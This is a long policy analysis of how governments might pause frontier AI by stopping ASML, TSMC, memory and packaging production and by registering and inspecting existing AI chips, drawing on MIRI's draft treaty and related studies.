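If ASML stopped delivering EUV machines, chipmakers would still have the ones already in use. Jacobs's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* describes a company document that counts 314 worldwide. ASML makes roughly 40–50 machines a year, so the halt would end fleet growth of about 13–16% a year. Fabs could keep running at full output, and designers could still improve their chips to get more computing power from each wafer.

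AI companies could also take wafers from other customers. The four big American designers used only about 12% of the world's advanced wafers in 2025, so the output of AI processors could in principle rise about eightfold without any new machines. AI computing power grows about 2.5 times a year. Even if all that growth had to come from extra wafers, an eightfold rise would sustain it for a little over two years, and better chip designs would extend that period. Phone makers would fight to keep their wafers, and memory and packaging would have to expand as well. Still, stopping deliveries of new machines alone would take years to slow AI much, and would never end the supply of new chips.

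Stopping maintenance would work faster. EUV machines need such frequent upkeep that they quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts, according to unnamed sources in a May 2024 Bloomberg report (run in the Bangkok Post as *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*), who did not say how quickly. In 2019, EUV machines were available only about 75% of the time even with ASML maintaining them, and a defective mirror could stop one for 48 hours, according to AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime*. Newer models are easier to repair, but *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a machine must hold its tolerances for months of continuous operation.

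If ASML withdrew its support, a fab could probably keep part of its fleet running for months by seizing ASML's nearby spare parts and stripping some machines to repair others. This is a guess, because ASML has never withdrawn support from a working EUV fab. ASML keeps spare parts close to its customers and meets more than 99% of requests within 24 hours, according to its *Customer support* page. Customers such as TSMC also do part of the routine maintenance themselves under joint contracts.

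China may provide a better test, although with older machines. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would end maintenance, software updates and spare parts for ASML's machines in Chinese fabs, which are thought to include more than 300 DUV machines (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026). In 2024, when the US government was pressing for a similar ban, Tom's Hardware expected the machines to become useless over time without servicing (*ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt the company*).

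Critics of the bill think it could backfire, because Chinese engineers would take apart, modify and copy the machines. The German technology site Hardwareluxx, in *Lithografie im Chipkrieg*, finds this argument plausible, since a company forced to maintain its own machines acquires knowledge it needs to build new ones. If so, withdrawing service is a poor way to stop a government determined to break a halt, because the machines would fail gradually and its engineers would have time to learn. A government that had agreed to a halt could order its fabs to switch the machines off.

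### Whether ASML can disable its machines remotely

PauseAI's statement that the pause button is in some ways already built depends on ASML being able to shut down machines remotely. The main evidence is the same Bloomberg report, whose sources said ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could remotely disable TSMC's EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry all declined to comment. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had told CNN that an invasion would leave the company's factory "non-operable", but that could also describe a factory that had only lost its foreign parts and support.

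ASML could reportedly trigger the shutdown through the software updates its machines need during maintenance (TNW, 2024). If so, the switch might work only while the customer kept accepting updates. A fab that expected a shutdown could refuse them and run the old software until something broke.

In the document Jacobs describes, which ASML circulated in Washington in 2026, the company also says that it can automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" in its EUV fleet and that customers cannot move a machine without its involvement. This would be very useful to inspectors enforcing a halt, but it is only evidence that ASML can monitor the machines, not that it can switch them off.

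A remote shut-off is plausible, though neither company has confirmed it. It would also be poorly targeted. The reported switch covers only EUV machines, so Chinese fabs using DUV would keep running, while production of advanced phone chips elsewhere would stop along with AI chips. In a halt, it would probably be most useful against a country that had agreed to close its fabs and then restarted them.

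### If TSMC, the memory makers or the packagers stopped

An AI chip spends about three months in the fab and eight weeks in packaging, so if TSMC started no new wafers but finished those in progress, new chips would keep appearing for about five months. At the late-2025 rate of 4.5 million H100-equivalents a quarter, those chips would add 7.5 million to the stock. At 9 million a quarter, a rough extrapolation for the third quarter of 2026, they would add 15 million. A government ordering a stop would have to decide whether to let the factories finish this work.

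Closing the packaging lines would end supply fastest, within about eight weeks if TSMC finished the chips already on them and immediately if it did not. Processors and memory would then pile up separately. Somebody would need to guard or destroy them, because packaging is one of the easier steps to replace, and Intel or a specialist packager might later be able to join the two.

If production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stopped, chip designers could use the memory they had already received. The three manufacturers have effectively sold out, so these reserves are probably small and would last a few months at most. A halt would require all three companies to stop, because if only SK Hynix did, Samsung and Micron would sell everything they made at a higher price. Designers could use ordinary memory instead, but their chips would be much slower.

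Closing the chip design companies would do little at first. TSMC already has the masks for Nvidia's current chips and could keep making those chips if Nvidia disappeared, as long as someone paid for them. The harm would come in later generations of chips, as it would if the design software companies closed. Closing a server assembler would barely matter.

### What phones and other electronics would lose

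Closing only the HBM and CoWoS lines would have very little effect on the supply of phones and laptops. Buyers might even benefit, because memory makers could shift some capacity back to ordinary memory. The closure would disrupt production of some networking equipment and scientific computers, which use the same packaging.

Closing the advanced wafer fabs would do far more damage. Existing devices would keep working, but manufacturers would have to go back to older processes that make worse chips. TSMC made the processors for the 2018 iPhones without EUV, so manufacturers could still make smartphones, but they would be slower or use more power. Phone makers would also compete with car and appliance makers for older production lines. Switching off the EUV machines would cause the same problems and also affect the most advanced memory.

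An order to stop only memory production and chip packaging would therefore be much easier for the public to accept, but the wafer fabs would stay ready to supply AI processors again.

### What real shortages have shown

Nobody has ever deliberately closed one of these links worldwide, but AI companies have faced several shortages. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, argues that TSMC has acted as a brake on AI. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, cloud companies soon began spending far more on data centres, but TSMC's investment fell in both 2023 and 2024. Those decisions limited supply for years afterwards. In late 2025, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all told investors that demand for AI computing exceeded their supply. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said customers had told him that chips were the bottleneck and that they had planned their power supplies years earlier.

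Thompson's account is good evidence that one company's decision can hold back the whole industry, and that money cannot quickly undo the effect. But the constraint was weak, and sales of AI computing power still grew quickly because TSMC expanded packaging and AI companies got a larger share of its output. If ASML stopped deliveries, the effect would probably be similar, and growth would continue for some time, but more slowly than customers wanted.

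In more recent shortages, much of the adjustment has come through higher prices. BlackRock portfolio managers cited in Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* estimated that prices for microchip components had risen 17-fold in a year, and they blamed soaring demand more than any failure of supply. When prices rise like this, buyers with less money than the AI companies lose out, so a partial closure of the memory industry could hurt makers of cheap electronics before it hurt the developers the government was trying to stop.

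The Iran war of 2026 caused a more sudden shock when Iranian attacks damaged the Ras Laffan complex in Qatar, the source of about 30% of the world's helium, which chipmakers need. One major supplier said it could no longer fulfil its contracts, and because of the damage, production could not restart immediately even if ships could again leave the Persian Gulf. The credit-rating agency Moody's said chipmakers could cope for a while with stored helium, long-term contracts and recycled gas.

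AI chip production did not collapse, as the jump in Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter showed. The war is a poor model for closing ASML or TSMC, because most of the world's helium came from elsewhere and chipmakers could reuse what they had. It is a better model for a halt that relied on withholding common materials. Chipmakers would use their stockpiles and look for other sellers, and governments might wait a long time for any result.

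### How long the existing chips would last

A complete production stop would leave developers with every chip they already had. If the stock is S chips and a fraction d of them fails each year, the number still working after t years is:

S(1 − d)ᵗ

If 10% of chips failed each year, half would still work after about 6.6 years. At 5% a year, half would still work after about 13.5 years. Measurements suggest that chips last much longer than the two or three years some analysts believe. If those analysts were right, stopping production would by itself come close to halting frontier AI.

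The best-known failure rate for modern AI chips comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. In 54 days Meta counted 148 GPU failures and 72 failures of the attached memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*. Together they amount to 1.3% of the chips, or about 9% a year. But Meta was counting faults that interrupted training, and some of the hardware may have been repairable, so the permanent loss rate was probably lower.

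Interruptions can be a very misleading measure of how long chips last. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) studied two Meta clusters with 24,000 A100s in total. Each eight-chip server failed about 6.5 times per thousand days in one cluster and 2.3 times in the other. If every failure had meant one dead chip, the clusters would have lost 30% and 11% of their chips per year, but many failures came from network links or file systems, and others were temporary errors that required no new hardware.

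*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), a university study, examined two and a half years of errors on a system with 1,168 Nvidia GPUs. Operators could clear many serious errors by resetting the chip or rebooting the server, and the servers were available 99.5% of the time.

The highest estimate comes from *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, which assumes that 30% of chips fail each year. It takes this rate from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. But Titan's GPUs had an unusual defect. They began to fail in 2016 because a resistor on their circuit boards was corroding, according to the laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*. The full study, by Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020), covers more than 100,000 GPU-years and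 finds that reliability depended heavily on cooling.

In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke reads the study's survival curves as showing that more than 95% of the Titan GPUs in the coolest part of each cabinet survived for three years, a loss of less than 2% a year. At GATE's rate, only about a third would have survived that long. After six years, survival was still above 90% for the GPUs nearest the cold air. It was above 60% for the worst-placed ones in the same section, a loss of about 8% a year.

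| Yearly loss | Basis | Working after 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Half lost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Titan's coolest section, first three years | 94% | 90% | 82% | 34 years |
| 5% | Illustration | 86% | 77% | 60% | 13.5 years |
| 9% | Meta's Llama 3 run | 75% | 62% | 39% | 7.3 years |
| 30% | *GATE* | 34% | 17% | 3% | 1.9 years |

The longer projections are uncertain because failure rates change with age. Titan's resistor problem appeared only after several years, and a similar defect in a popular AI chip could disable much of the stock at once. Operators who could not buy replacements would also have a strong reason to make their chips last longer, which they could do by running them cooler or less often.

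Much of the belief that AI chips have very short lives comes from one anonymous source. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, gives a range of one to three years, based partly on a claim by an unnamed Google architect. Goedecke traced the claim to a social media post quoting what looks like a paid interview, in which a confident answer would have helped the expert get more work. He contrasts it with Google's claim that it has eight-year-old TPUs in full use, and with a February 2026 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020.

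Other estimates measure how long a chip is worth using rather than how long it works. Epoch AI calculated that, for recent chip designs, a median of 3.9 years passed between their release and their last use in training one of the ten largest models of the time. An analyst quoted by SpaceDaily said that chips can lose 85–90% of their market value within three or four years. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* reports that the three largest cloud companies use a longer estimate in their accounts, and by 2023 had all settled on a useful life of six years.

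Old chips lose value mainly because better ones replace them. As CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains, a data centre with a limited power supply can earn more by giving its electricity to newer chips that do more work per watt. Scrapping an old chip may then be profitable even if it still works perfectly. If chip production stopped, nobody could buy anything better, so an old H100 would probably gain value, and its owner would keep it running until it broke.

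Waiting for the stock to wear out would therefore be a very slow way to halt AI. If a frontier training run needs 100,000 chips, a company with one million would still have enough after 24 years at a 9% annual loss rate, and for about 45 years at 5%.

A production stop would cap the amount of computation the world could do in a year, but developers could still do larger training runs by using the same chips for longer or taking chips away from serving customers. At the speed assumed earlier in the report, 100,000 H100s running for a full year would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, four times as much as in the 87-day example. AI services would keep running on the remaining chips. Halting frontier training would therefore also require the controls on existing chips that most advocates propose.

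### The overhang objection

Some critics of a pause worry about what would happen if governments stopped large training runs but let chip production continue. Unused chips would pile up, creating what is known as a hardware overhang. If the ban ended or broke down, developers could use all those chips at once, and the next model might be far more capable than the last. Society would have had no experience with the systems in between.

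If the world's AI computing power grew 2.5-fold a year during a three-year ban on training, it would end up about 16 times greater. A developer with the same share as before could then complete a training run in a week instead of nearly four months. Growth would probably be slower than this, because the ban would remove one of the main reasons to buy chips, although companies would still want them for running existing models.

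Developers might also struggle to use so many chips at once. Kokolis and colleagues projected that a job on 16,384 A100s would fail every 1.8 hours on average, and one on 131,072 about every 14 minutes. Companies normally learn to handle such problems as their training runs grow. After a long ban, they would have to handle several increases in scale at once, which might spread the jump in scale over months or years without preventing it.

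If chip production stopped and 9% of existing chips were lost each year, the stock would be about a quarter smaller after three years. If production then resumed, the factories would need months to deliver their first chips and longer to return to their old rate of growth. Freezing production at its current level would be much less effective, because the stock would keep growing until yearly losses equalled yearly output. At the same loss rate, that would happen when the stock reached about eleven years' worth of production.

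The advocates' plans differ on whether to stop chip production. Yudkowsky and Soares would end production of AI chips. MIRI's draft treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would instead track new chips, prohibit groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, and ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. People could still use new chips for existing AI, which might make the treaty easier to accept. But if the treaty collapsed after some years, its members could have many more chips than when they signed.

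Neither approach to chips prevents an overhang in algorithms, because researchers could keep finding better training methods during a halt. Developers could then apply several years of improvements to the old chips once the halt ended. Scher and colleagues would restrict some AI research partly because better algorithms could make AI more capable even without large training runs.

Companies that expected a production stop would also try to buy as many chips as possible beforehand. They could not increase total output much at short notice, but they could outbid other customers for the chips factories were already making.

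## The chips already installed

A frontier training run on 200,000 chips would use only about 1% of the world's AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI data to put worldwide production at 20.2 million H100-equivalents as of the end of 2025. A halt that covered 99% of those chips could still fail if one determined developer held the other 1%.

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from unmonitored chips depends on how many exist, however small their share of the total. They therefore disagree with plans to monitor only new chips, which assume that rapid production will soon make the old stock unimportant. They also think voluntary registration would fail, because some owners would refuse and the American and Chinese governments would each assume that the other was holding chips back.

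### Who owns them

The 20.2 million figure counts chips sold, some of which had not yet been installed. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running at the end of 2025, assuming a one-quarter delay between sale and installation. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year from the 4.5 million of late 2025, buyers received roughly another 22 million chips in the first nine months of 2026. This is an extrapolation, but it would mean the stock has more than doubled since the end of 2025.

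Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about a quarter of the total, mostly in its own TPUs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share of Chinese companies at just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing power rented abroad.

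The American government could therefore learn about most of the stock from the records of five companies. These companies' share has grown, although the number of chips outside them has grown too, and Yudkowsky and Soares worry that chips are ending up in more places every month. The companies' share may now be starting to fall. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia reported its growth in the quarter ending January 2026 came mainly from other customers.

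The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that train frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier AI group 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates are rough, and DeepMind's figure could be between 1 million and 2.5 million. Together the five used about 6 million, less than a third of all the chips sold. Other chips do work such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see, but most of them could also train models. Inspectors who monitored only the leading developers would therefore miss most of the chips.

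Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not cover where the chips are. American companies often build data centres abroad, and a significant minority of chips belong to smaller owners that Epoch AI has not identified individually. To enforce a halt, governments would need a much better register than any that is public.

### Registering and moving the chips

MIRI's draft agreement would begin with such a register. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council, and a technical body under it would coordinate inspections. Each member country would have 120 days to find every group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents and report its location, the type and number of chips, and how they were connected. The country would have to update the register at least every 90 days and would need the technical body's approval before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the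 register until inspectors certified their destruction, so that nobody could write them off and then repair them.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares them to the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory, and very few individuals own that much hardware. However, the limit applies to memory as well as speed. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes in total, so five of Nvidia's B300s, with 288 gigabytes each, would exceed the limit.

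Owners would then have to keep their registered chips in facilities that inspectors could monitor. A large data centre could usually stay where it was, under the same ownership, once inspectors had installed cameras and other security equipment. Owners of groups of chips smaller than about 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to send them to a larger site and use them remotely, much as cloud customers already do. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, and only this one would consolidate chips this way.

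### Checking what the chips do

The chips could keep running existing AI models, so inspectors would have to distinguish permitted work from forbidden training. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips, and would also use cameras and measure power use and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors would rerun some of the declared work to check that the results matched. Training requires much faster connections between chips than answering customers' questions does, so inspectors could also limit connection speeds. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

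A government that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to give access within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. The executive council would have to approve every inspection by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China, so as drafted, either country could block an inspection on its own territory. This veto is a serious weakness in a plan meant for governments that do not trust each other, although using it would arouse suspicion and both countries would keep using their own satellites and spies.

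The agreement would monitor or forbid training runs above certain amounts of computation, called compute thresholds. Anyone could carry out a run below 10²² FLOP without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to show inspectors its code and training data in advance, use only approved methods, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The agreement would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, with some exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. For further training of existing models, the ban would start at 10²³ FLOP.

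These limits are low. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a dangerous system, and because better algorithms will get more out of the same computation.

Others would set the limit much higher. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Aguirre would ban runs above 10²⁷ and require licences from 10²⁵, as would Miotti and colleagues. A limit of 10²⁷ would allow runs about three times as large as the 3 × 10²⁶ example used earlier, so developers could keep training more capable systems for a while unless the licensing authorities stopped them.

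### What 16 chips could do

The limit of 16 chips is meant to make forbidden training impractically slow on unmonitored hardware. An H100 has a rated speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If 16 of them sustained 40% of that speed, the time they would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP is:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

An owner could break the training limit in about five years without registering a chip. Scher and colleagues estimate two years, because they assume 50% utilisation and a less precise form of arithmetic that the H100 can do twice as fast. The resulting model would still be trained with less computation than DeepSeek's V3.

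The table shows how quickly larger groups could train a model at 40% utilisation, and when Scher and colleagues expect governments to have registered them.

| H100s in the group | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 87 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 2.4 years | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 24 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 9–10 months | About 240 years | Day 100 |
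| 16 | 5 years | About 1,500 years | Year 2 |

The last date conflicts with the agreement, which gives countries 120 days to find and consolidate every group above 16. The delay would probably do little harm. Most chips are in a fairly small number of large data centres, which inspectors could reach first, and a group of 50 H100s would need about 19 months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

Scher and colleagues believe their plan would be "technically sufficient to forestall the development of ASI [artificial superintelligence] if implemented today". They add that advances in AI capabilities or in how developers build AI could weaken the plan. They first published this judgement in November 2025 and repeated it word for word in the July 2026 conference version.

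The plan lets people keep using existing models, which is safe only if those models cannot do much to help build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues thought the models available in August 2025 met this condition. If a model could do a large part of AI research itself, inspectors would also have to control what people used it for, which would be much harder to verify than a ban on training. Amodei said in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, which is a good reason to repeat the assessment.

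### Where enforcement would fail first

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, tried to work out where plans like MIRI's would fail. They divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping forbidden work on registered chips, ensuring new chips go to monitored sites, and finding undeclared existing chips. For each task they look for an "enforcement breaking point", the compute threshold below which a policy no longer works. A search that can find a group of 100,000 chips may be useless if better algorithms make a group of 1,000 dangerous.

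The eight proposals under comparison contain more measures for controlling registered chips than for finding undeclared ones. Seven of the eight would send inspectors into data centres. Two of them, one by Aguirre and one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, include no measures for finding hidden sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect control of registered chips to remain feasible even if the threshold falls, although it would cost more. If monitoring failed, inspectors could cut the power to a whole site. New chips should also be easy to track because few factories make them, and governments could stop production if tracking failed. A secret fab might become practical if dangerous AI came to need far fewer chips, but it would be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

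Koopmanschap and Barten think enforcement would fail first in the search for undeclared chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million had gone to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden group.

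The bound is not very reassuring, because a million chips would be enough for ten training runs of 100,000 chips each. But the untraced chips are extremely unlikely to all belong to one secret project. Many probably belong to ordinary companies and universities that have never had a reason to disclose them.

Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI's public catalogue of large data centres covered sites with only 15% of the stock, or about 3 million H100-equivalents. That share is a poor guide to what governments could find, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could confirm from sources such as permits, company documents and satellite images. A government could order owners to disclose where their chips are.

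### The smallest site a search would find

The detection limit is the size of the smallest group of chips that a search would probably find. Koopmanschap and Barten put it at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, provided nobody is trying to conceal the site. A group that size draws about 10 megawatts, so its data centre needs large cooling equipment. The building may cover only about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of US commercial buildings up to nine times that size have a cooling tower. Smaller data centres use much the same cooling equipment as ordinary commercial buildings, so they are much harder to recognise from above.

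Koopmanschap and Barten's evidence from satellite images comes from a single study, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres. The program found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to show exactly where detection begins to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies might find smaller sites by combining satellite images with other information.

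Scher and colleagues reach a similar estimate. They think intelligence services could probably find groups of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about groups of 1,000, and expect groups below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Inspectors would have a manageable number of sites to check if they covered only data centres above 10 megawatts. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that there were between 335 and 1,325 of these worldwide, including those without AI chips. They thought this was probably an undercount, and the number has presumably risen since. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. Pilz and Heim estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres were above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough power for about 100 H100-equivalents.

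Deliberate concealment would make the search less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They say they investigated concealment only briefly and consider its effects very uncertain.

How much this matters depends on the size of training run that governments want to prevent. A hidden group of 10,000 H100s could pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, but would need more than two years to reach 3 × 10²⁶. A group of 100,000 could reach the higher figure in less than three months. A search could make secret frontier training slow or risky if that training required about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but it could not enforce a ban at 10²⁴, because groups of chips far below the detection limit could break the ban within weeks or months.

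To enforce the lower limit, governments would have to rely on sales records, interviews and whistleblowers. Even a small secret project needs suppliers and technicians, any of whom might report it, and MIRI's draft would offer asylum to those who did. Scher and colleagues expect governments to sign such an agreement only if fear of AI is already widespread, so people inside a secret project might share that fear. This argument is plausible, but it is much harder to test than a satellite's ability to find a building.

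More efficient chips also increase the amount of computing power that can go undetected, because satellites and electricity records show heat and power use, not computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents and 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, or about 1.9 kilowatts each. Two years later it had 1.7 million and 1.9 gigawatts, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. At those rates, a 10-megawatt site could have run about 5,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 and 9,000 in 2025. Halting the production of better chips would stop this trend.

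If governments could reliably track new chips, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine whether governments would have the legal authority to search, or how China and the United States would check each other's work. They also leave out consumer graphics chips, which might matter if training came to need much less hardware or developers learned to spread it over many small sites.

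### Checking a chip's location remotely

Inspectors might need fewer visits if they could verify chips' locations remotely. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of its verification research outlines a method in which several servers in known places would send a chip a message and time its reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply means that the chip is close to the server.

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a reply over fibre arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Each server's measurement places the chip within a circle around that server, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. The method could show that a chip was still in the expected region, but not which building it was in.

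The servers would also need to verify that the right chip had replied. A chip can prove its identity with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. MIRI warns that current security features would not stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key and using it to report a false location. These features might be good enough against most private owners, but an agreement between rival governments would need much stronger protection.

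Existing AI chips also lack the firmware for such checks, and their owners could refuse to install it. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues that it would take two to five years to develop controls secure enough for use between governments that might secretly cheat. They are hopeful that engineers could then add these controls to existing chips within another one to two years. Until then, inspectors would have to visit in person. Even with the controls, remote checks would do little to find hidden chips, because a server can check only registered chips.

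### If a country restarted training

Registered chips would also be a risk. A country that openly broke the agreement would already have working data centres, so other governments would have little time to respond.

Krueger's plan to remove the chips and the factories would give other governments much more time, because a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues accept this, but they would still keep the chips because existing AI is useful and governments would find the agreement easier to accept. They think good monitoring and a firm willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. If the chips were consolidated, other governments would at least know where most of them were.

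Under MIRI's draft, a country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and either surrender its registered chips or make them permanently unusable. A government determined to train a new model might ignore this, as North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, such as kill-switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, or moving important data centres to third countries. Either safeguard would require a government to give foreigners the power to shut down AI services its economy relied on.

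## Which governments could close the supply chain, and whether they would

The Dutch government has kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019, which is the clearest evidence that a government can close a link in the AI chip supply chain. No government has closed one to every customer. The Netherlands, Germany, the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan hold most of the legal power to do so, but only China can close the chip factories on its territory.

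### Who has legal power over each link

ASML needs a licence from the Dutch government to export its EUV machines. Van der Lugt (2024), in *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, explains that the machines are on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate their export rules for technology with military uses. Bruegel's *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* notes that export controls remain a national power, so the European Union (EU) usually plays a minor role in talks about ASML.

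To stop all exports, the Dutch government would have to treat Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and Japan as it now treats China. It would also need legal grounds that could survive a challenge from ASML. Most goods move freely inside the EU, so an export ban would not cover shipments to Intel's fab in Ireland.

Germany could stop the production of new EUV machines without Dutch consent, because two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf, make the mirrors and the laser. But these parts go to another EU country, so Germany would need a special national measure to block the shipments.

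American law covers more of the chain than any other country's. The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with certain American technology or software, or in factories that depend on equipment derived from it. A company that sells such goods to a restricted customer without an American licence risks penalties and the loss of its American suppliers. In 2020 the US government used the rule against Huawei, and TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips even though neither company is American. Nearly every advanced fab uses American equipment, so the rule could cover Korean memory as well as Taiwanese processors.

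The United States can also claim control over a foreign machine because it contains American parts. It did so in October 2023, when it restricted Chinese purchases of two older ASML models that Dutch rules did not yet cover. tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, a Croatian report based on Reuters, describes how members of the Dutch parliament then asked what the decision meant for national sovereignty, while ASML struggled to get licences from two governments at once. In September 2024 the Netherlands took over the licensing of these machines and copied the relevant American wording into its own rules.

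Export controls leave a major gap in any halt because they apply only to goods that cross a border. The FDPR would not stop a fab in Arizona from supplying a data centre in Texas. To stop that, the US government would need emergency powers or a new law, and would probably have to compensate the owners.

Taiwan has the most direct power over TSMC. It licenses exports of strategic technology, and in 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list of restricted customers. South Korea classifies advanced memory as a "national core technology" and can stop companies from transferring it abroad. Japan has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since 2023. In 2019, during a diplomatic dispute, it tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea, but Korean production continued. These governments would have to go well beyond such controls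 to close factories at home.

### What the ban on EUV sales to China proves

The Netherlands approved an EUV export licence for China in 2018, according to van der Lugt, and the US government pressed it to reconsider. The Dutch government withdrew the licence in 2019, after Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House, and ASML's first EUV sale to China fell through at the last minute.

No EUV machine has gone to China since then, according to *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026). The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine* reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has told ASML he is concerned that one may have got through, but ASML says this is impossible. Even if one did, a single machine in seven years would add little to China's output, though engineers might learn a lot from it.

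A government can therefore keep the only supplier of a machine from serving a rich and determined customer for years. But the ban targeted a single country, and ASML could still sell the same machines to TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Those companies lost nothing, and the ban held back their Chinese competitors. A halt would cut off their own supply and leave ASML with almost no customers.

The ban also came before China had any EUV machines, whereas a halt would have to deal with more than 300 that already work. Chinese fabs got around the ban by making AI chips with DUV machines, though this is slower and more expensive.

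### The proposal that Europe act alone

A comment piece from around early September 2026, reposted by the Argentine website Formosa Deportiva, proposes that the EU ban all exports of ASML's machines. Its author thinks an international agreement is unlikely because every country fears being at the mercy of whoever wins the AI race. The best remaining hope is a single government or bloc that controls a chokepoint and has a reason to close it.

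The author thinks Europe has such a reason. It is far behind the United States in AI models and data centres, and a freeze would stop the gap from growing. At best, companies would move more of the supply chain to Europe, where EU regulators could oversee it. The author admits that this outcome is far-fetched and that the United States would more likely cut off ASML's American suppliers, but believes the ban would serve Europe's interests even then.

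The piece also argues that Europe will lose this power unless it uses it soon, because each exported machine helps someone build a fab elsewhere and each year gives China and the United States more time to copy the technology.

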